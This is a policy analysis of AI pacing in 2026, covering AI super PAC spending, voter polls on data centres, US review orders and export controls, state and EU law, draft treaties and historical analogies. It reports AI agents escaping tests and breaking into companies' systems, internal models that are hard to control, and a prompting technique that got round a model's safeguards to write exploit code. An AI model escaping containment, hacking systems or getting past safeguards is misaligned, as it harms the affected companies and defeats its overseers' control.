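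About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But there are more than 8 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one-hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether waiting would make AI safer. Amodei thinks it would. Someone who expects China to take the lead during that year might think a delay would both lead to more deaths and leave the world in more danger.

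Supporters of data centres point to their economic benefits. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a Newsweek panel that parts of the country were looking for economic development and that a ban on building data centres would be a mistake. A region that refuses them gives up tax revenue and construction work, while its residents still use AI run from elsewhere.

Opponents of a slowdown in AI development have relied more on a few very rich donors than on large numbers of supporters, and they use the donors' money to influence who writes the rules.

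### Money in the midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

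A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Voters heard two sides of the debate, but leaders of frontier companies helped fund both. Neither network's stated aim is to halt AGI development.

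Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's loss was therefore a less clear warning to other politicians than it seemed.

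The networks were more cautious after that. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where spending can win goodwill from legislators but can't change who is elected. In October even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sataua gives the results of several races in which the networks took a risk.

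| Race | Leading the Future and allies backed | Public First backed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Carolina, Senate** | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | – | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1–46.7% |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $0.3 million | Ricketts, 50.3–43.7% |
| **Florida, 25th House district** | Jared Moskowitz (D), $0.3 million | Scott Singer (R), $0.9 million | Moskowitz, 51.5–46.4% |
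| **Montana, 1st House district** | Aaron Flint (R), $0.6 million | – | Sam Forstag (D), 51.5–45.7% |

Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Party explains these four results better than a backlash against candidates with AI backing does. Democrats won all three of their races against Republicans, including the one in Florida where the network that wants stricter rules supported the Republican. In Nebraska the Republican beat an independent. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

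*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The same caution applies here, and much of the money came from cryptocurrency companies with concerns other than AI.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) examined the records of members of Congress who lost their seats. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, it had rated 13 as AI "boosters". But Republicans were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were. Showing that this support lost them votes would require knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, and comparing members from similar districts.

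### Whether AI moved votes

Poll results on how much AI mattered in the November 2026 elections seem contradictory. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. In an October NBC News poll, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country.

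The difference is mainly in the questions. A voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy as that issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy. The issues also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that people's main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, so some who named the cost of living may have had data centres in mind. Its author, who supports building data centres, thinks the backlash hurt Republicans.

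Most voters who opposed having a data centre nearby backed Democrats, according to CBS News. An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that publicised the figure, wants Democrats to believe it. Neither poll shows that the issue changed anyone's vote, since people who already preferred Democrats may have trusted them more on many issues, including this one. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

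Advertising provides some evidence in the other direction, as Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the message, in which case the advertisements didn't cause the poorer results.

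Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the defeated governor of Texas, had also grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, as had Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won. The campaign against data centres may have its largest effect through politicians who respond to public opinion before anyone has shown that it decides elections.

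Politicians' responses depend on what they think voters are angry about. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mamo found that voters were upset less by anything specific about AI than by a feeling that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. Slower AI development might ease that feeling. But a governor can address complaints about electricity bills by making data centres pay for their own power lines, which would barely slow AI research.

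## Government oversight of frontier AI development

Unlike campaigners and employees, a government can order a frontier company to slow down. Officials could intervene when a company trains a model, when its staff and AI agents use the model internally, or when it releases the model to customers. Most measures in place by December 2026 applied at release.

| Measure | Decision it reaches | Force |
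|---|---|---|
| **US order on early access** | Release | Voluntary |
| **US export controls on two Claude models** | Release, plus use by foreign staff | Binding for 18 days |
| **White House accord** | Training and release | Voluntary |
| **California's SB 53** | Mainly release, with some reporting on internal use | Binding |
| **EU AI Act** | Mainly release; lawyers dispute the rest | Binding |
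| **Proposed treaties on superintelligence** | Research and training | Not in force |

Two other American measures apply to earlier stages of development. Limits on chip exports restrict training, but only abroad. The NSA's reported request for a pause in research covered only cryptography.

### Early access to new models

The Trump administration began by removing AI rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a January 2025 order directed officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that a plan published that July treated AI development as a race, mainly against China. Policy began to change in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

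Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It has the director of the NSA decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A company may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text in the Federal Register, says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models.

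An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. Lawfare reports that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. They worried about losing ground to China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Industry pressure therefore helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, but the order still went ahead.

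According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a dangerous model could escape this review if its developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or there was too little time to find the problem. The criteria cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would fall outside them.

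### Two models off the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that got round some of its safeguards. It identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

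On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It therefore applied to some internal use as well as to release.

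The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department require a company, by private letter, to get a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but cutting off every foreigner from a commercial AI model was unprecedented.

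By Anthropic's account, the evidence against Fable was weak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much less capable ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

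The controls ended on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. The government had forced a frontier company to withdraw its best product within hours and change its safeguards within weeks, which no open letter or protest had come close to doing. The changes concerned who could use the model and for what, and Anthropic doesn't mention any effect on how fast it trained the next one.

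### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 without being formally ordered to. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. It said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed.

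Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence, although none would alone. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's aims, reached the same conclusion the day OpenAI limited its release. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had just lost a product overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an order. In the two-company game, the controls on Anthropic raised the penalty other companies expected for refusing.

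Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the US system for overseeing frontier AI has no criteria, deadlines or appeals process that the public can see. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration agreed on a voluntary framework with the largest companies in early August but kept it private. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

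Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test for hacking ability could help hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that officials should disclose which kinds of capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence they apply. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* pointed out that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, so even they may not know how the review system works.

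Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and some observers suspected that the export controls were a further punishment.

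### The cost of holding models back

Even fair restrictions have drawbacks. The hacking abilities that worry officials also help people find and repair flaws in their own systems, so delaying a model's release keeps a useful tool from hospitals and banks as well as criminals. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. War on the Rocks argues that Chinese models are nearly as good, cheaper and increasingly easy to deploy, so each unpredictable interruption gives foreign customers a reason to switch.

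Switching would also take those customers beyond the reach of American controls. Fable ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could turn it off. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and a developer can't recall weights once it has published them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Nobody has measured how many customers left because of the interruptions in June, which lasted less than three weeks each. Customers could plan around a regular wait more easily, but foreign competitors that didn't have to wait would still gain ground. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, they would gain about a fifth in effective compute over 30 days.

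These objections apply most strongly to improvised restrictions. War on the Rocks concludes from the same episode that the country needs a standing body to review models, which the June order was written to avoid. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Both would replace the present arrangement with stronger formal powers because they think companies and allies could cope better with published rules.

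### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth signatory was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

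- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, but it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord says that laws might follow.

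The outside auditor could matter most because the company chooses the people in the other three layers. But the wording, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, doesn't specify what the auditor may see. A company could comply by hiring a firm just to read its paperwork. Companies' patchy record of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House isn't encouraging either.

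### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, two weeks before signing the accord, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

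The attack on Hugging Face, the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement and public opinion all came before this shift, and any of them might have caused it. But the administration took its strongest actions, the order and export controls, in June, after the announcement of Mythos and the Amazon researchers' report. The attack and the statement came in July, so they couldn't have caused those actions. The order is about cyber defence and doesn't mention public worry about the pace of AI.

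The incidents probably influenced the accord. Its first layer commits companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, and three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done so or had escaped from tests. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to those failures. Still, Trump used the word "hoax" about two months after the Hugging Face attack, so that incident alone didn't change his mind. Further disclosures in September, and the chief executives who were by then asking for a slower pace, may have added to the pressure.

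The employees' influence is less evident. They had asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development, but the accord includes nothing like that. The United States did agree to talks with China about AI in September, but governments had their own reasons for that.

Public opinion hardly changed between February and September, so it can't by itself explain a sudden change in September. The approaching midterm elections may have made Trump pay more attention to what voters already thought. His rejection of robust regulation 16 days after the vote fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that he accepted voluntary promises and opposed binding rules throughout the autumn, and mainly changed how he talked about the danger.

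### State laws

California's first attempt at oversight would have gone furthest in regulating development. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors every year. The legislature passed it in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether their uses were risky, and could give the public a false sense of security.

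A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It applies most fully to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
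- regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which strengthens the professional norm of reporting them. Detection depends on that norm. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026, so the fine is unlikely to deter it as much as bad publicity would.

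New York's RAISE Act, co-written by Alex Bores, became milder in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped the ban. The final law requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the companies. It takes effect in January 2027.

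There is little evidence that SB 53 has changed what companies do. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before the law required them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The law would not have prevented this, because a company may revise its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons. SB 53 did, however, make following a published framework a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise. The same month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the group had misread the framework.

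OpenAI's extra safety tests for GPT-6 Astra are perhaps the best candidate for an effect of government oversight. The company delayed the release because its framework called for the tests, and by then California law required it to follow that framework. OpenAI might have done the same without the law, as it had with earlier models.

The law may also cover fewer models over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model today could train an equally good one next year with a third as many, which would put it below the threshold. The most advanced models have usually grown fast enough to make up for this, but a rule based on computing power becomes less reliable as efficiency improves.

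On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They said this would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their own laws don't provide for such a framework, and the sponsors, who are well placed to judge those laws, evidently didn't think they could control the pace of development.

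The federal government may also override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to challenge these laws in court and revived a plan to withhold federal money from states that pass them, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the requirements of the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national rule would spare companies from having to comply with several slightly different ones. But the states have acted while Congress hasn't, and a weak federal law that replaced theirs could leave the country with less oversight than it has now.

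### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding law on frontier models outside China. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

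The first serious use of these powers may concern events before release. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed intrusions by AI agents that escaped from tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

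Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover tests that a company runs before it puts a model on the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage. Legislators included the exemption so that laboratories wouldn't have to satisfy product rules for every experiment. Without it, European research could suffer.

The same article of the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission could cite this exclusion because the agents reached real companies over the internet, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission could also point to the Act's preamble, under which makers of the most capable models should manage each model's risks throughout its life. If a company already sells one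 version in Europe, officials could argue that its duties extend to tests of closely related versions. That argument is weaker for a wholly new model that no customer has used.

If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will be able to fine them for what a finished product does but not for an accident during development. Even if the Commission wins, an investigation would begin after the damage and take months. The Act gives officials no general power to approve a model before release.

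### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

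Control at release works least well for models that a company has not released. Under the June order, the government's 30 days count back from the date when a company plans to share a model with partners, so a company with no such plan need not show the model to anyone. It can meanwhile use the model to help build a more capable successor. Unreleased models can also do harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing.

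Stricter release rules could encourage companies to keep more of their work internal. This incentive is limited because training is expensive and most of the money comes from customers. But if AI research becomes the most valuable use of a model, a company could afford to wait longer before selling access to it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large AI developers as organisations, rather than particular models or their uses. Dean Ball later worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, so support for the idea isn't limited to people who want to stop AI development. Such a regulator could examine a company's security, testing and internal use of AI whether or not the company planned to release a model. SB 53's summaries of internal risk are a small step in that direction, and Amodei's principles for a federal law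 would go much further.

Overseeing AI development is more intrusive than testing a finished product. Officials would see trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. American courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance, so an attempt to classify AI research would have to be narrow. An agency that wanted to approve training runs would have to go through slow rule-making and would probably need new authority from Congress. A regulator with the power to inspect everything could also misuse that power, a reasonable fear after the secrecy of 2026.

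### Talks with China and the Paris Call

American officials often give competition with China as the reason they can't slow development, so an agreement with China could remove their main objection. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

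Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account included a reference to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even if both governments are sincere, a rule about military decisions would not restrict what AI systems companies train.

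Smaller groups of countries have put more in writing. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Most of the companies that signed had already accepted outside testing.

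### Treaties to halt superintelligence

Some researchers want governments to go much further and forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Under a draft treaty from November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and supervise runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a site that inspectors could monitor. They would also prohibit research that makes it easier to build superintelligence or evade the treaty.

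The drafters accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, but think racing would be worse. Opponents would add that it would delay medical and scientific advances and give governments more power over ordinary research. Whether the treaty is justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is without it, the question on which experts differ most.

The treaty's success also depends on whether members could detect cheating. Large training runs are fairly easy to find, since they need a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Smaller runs are harder to find. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so a few hidden machines would pose little danger. But 1,600 chips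 would need only 18 days, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building with a power supply of two or three megawatts. Governments would therefore have to account for chips that companies bought years before the treaty, including smuggled ones.

Better algorithms would make the inspectors' task harder each year. If efficiency kept tripling annually, four years of progress would let a run at the legal limit achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. But a new algorithm can start as a few pages of notes, which inspectors can't detect with satellite images or electricity measurements. They would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and people willing to report their colleagues.

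## How well the earlier technologies predict the course of AGI

People who want a treaty on AI often point to nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign that governments can control a dangerous technology. This is an argument by analogy, in which AI will probably have the same outcome as an earlier technology because the two share certain features.

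The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that an inference from analogy is only as good as the causal link between the shared features and the outcome. For example, the 1974 halt to some genetic experiments held, and it helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique, because this made agreement easier. The number of capable laboratories is therefore a better basis for predicting whether a halt in AI research would last than the month in which it starts. A fair test also needs a prediction specific enough to turn out wrong.

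### Lessons from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that ideas would leak even from an AI company with security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a company that put off safety research until it had nearly built AGI would have little time for it. Boudreaux and colleagues expect countries to reject any plan that locks in a rival's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from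 getting the bomb. Jeffrey Ding finds that countries need a great deal of trust to help each other with complex safety technology, because each may reveal sensitive information in the process.

Writers on domestic rules are the most optimistic. Some want AI developers to show, as nuclear operators must, that they have kept particular risks below a preset limit.

Most of the works that discuss an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI stress the idea's limits. Software changes quickly and is hard to inspect, private companies lead the field, and governments don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. This last contrast overstates how much agreement helped in the 1940s, since the Baruch Plan failed despite it.

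Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, draws attention to past failures and makes ambitious proposals respectable. None of these uses involves predicting the course of AGI. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from seizing a lead in superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. Nuclear history helped them describe the idea, but it can't show that threats of sabotage would work.

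Hatz also selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the review is weak evidence of how often the comparison misleads. Hatz warns that history can't show what would have happened under different choices, and that AI may change so fast that the best analogy is outdated before researchers finish studying it.

### Three American precedents

In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser discuss the polygraph, or "lie detector", alongside nuclear secrecy and recombinant DNA. A federal court rejected polygraph evidence in the 1920s, yet by 1983 American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants. Keeping an unreliable technology out of court did little to limit its use elsewhere. Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition, which police forces buy from companies with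 hardly any oversight.

Aidinoff and Kaiser use their nuclear example to warn about oversight itself. After World War II, the FBI and Congress investigated scientists who had campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and officials cited national security to keep relevant information from the scientists' lawyers. Aidinoff and Kaiser also want people from outside the research community to review a technology repeatedly as its uses change.

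The essay omits that in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using the polygraph. The polygraph was therefore regulated late rather than never, which weakens the contrast with recombinant DNA. It also shows how much the lesson drawn from a precedent depends on where the account of it ends.

### Five technologies compared

The table describes recombinant DNA as it was in 1974 and AGI research as it was in 2026.

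| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | GM crops | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | Nine states | 34 countries have had plants | A few laboratories, soon many more | A few large companies | A few frontier companies, with Chinese developers close behind |
| **Physical bottleneck** | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Sites, fuel and heavy engineering | None | Farmland, which is easy to inspect | Advanced chips and electricity |
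| **Definition of the forbidden act** | Clear for a test, less so for enrichment | Clear | Clear: two types of experiment | Clear until gene editing | Unclear |
| **Visibility of harm** | Obvious after Hiroshima | Rare accidents, heavily reported | Hypothetical | Mostly feared | AI agents broke into companies' systems; no catastrophe |
| **Military value** | Very high | Indirect | Not yet important | None | High; the NSA's director decides which models need review |
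| **Private investment** | Little | Large, with state support | Almost none | Large | Very large; hardware spending grows about 2.5 times a year |
| **Substitutes** | An ally's protection | Coal, gas and oil | Older laboratory methods | Ordinary crops | Rival, older or specialised models |
| **Speed of change** | Fission to bomb in under seven years | Years to build each plant | A new method within months | Years for each variety | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as in 2024–25 |

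None of the earlier technologies closely matches AGI. People who care most about the number of actors, the bottleneck and military value will compare it to nuclear weapons, while those who care most about investment, substitutes and products already on sale will compare it to GM crops. Which features matter depends on the question. For example, a treaty requires something inspectors can count, while a voluntary halt requires people to agree on what they are giving up.

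*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that training a leading model takes enormous resources, but once its developer releases the weights, other people can copy it cheaply. AI therefore resembles the atomic bomb during training and recombinant DNA after release.

### Whether a halt to automated AI research could hold

The conditions that helped the 1974 moratorium suggest how long the frontier companies would keep a voluntary agreement to stop using AI to do AI research until they understood the risks better.

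The small number of companies and the support for pacing among their senior scientists would both help, although that support does not go as far as the promise Paul Berg's group made.

Defining capabilities research would be much harder. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to limit the share of computing power they spend on it, but concede that it is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a broad definition because they would rather include harmless work than miss something that speeds up AI. They also largely ignore work that needs little computing. A company would have good reason to dispute the inclusion of harmless work and to exploit the gap for work that needs little computing.

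Companies may not know whether they have reached the point where they meant to stop. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on its observations of current ones. According to a document dated the previous day, Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true, but rivals cannot easily check a threshold that depends on a forecast.

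The rewards for cheating are also larger. A biologist working in secret in 1974 would have gained little, but an AI company can use a secret discovery in its next product. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a company that secretly continued for six months while its rivals stopped would make as much progress as previously took 8 to 18 months.

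AI companies have managed short pauses, as the biologists did, but a long pause has a further problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that if companies limit training but keep looking for better methods, they accumulate unused improvements. A thief could take these, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Larsen and his colleagues still favour such limits, because time gained now may be worth some faster progress later.

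An open-ended voluntary halt would therefore probably break down within months, more likely because people disagreed about what counts as AI research than because they openly defied it. A halt to one measurable activity, such as training runs above a certain size, could well hold for a few weeks. If the leading companies kept up a broad halt for six months without a law or outside audits, it would have been a mistake to use the 1974 case this way.

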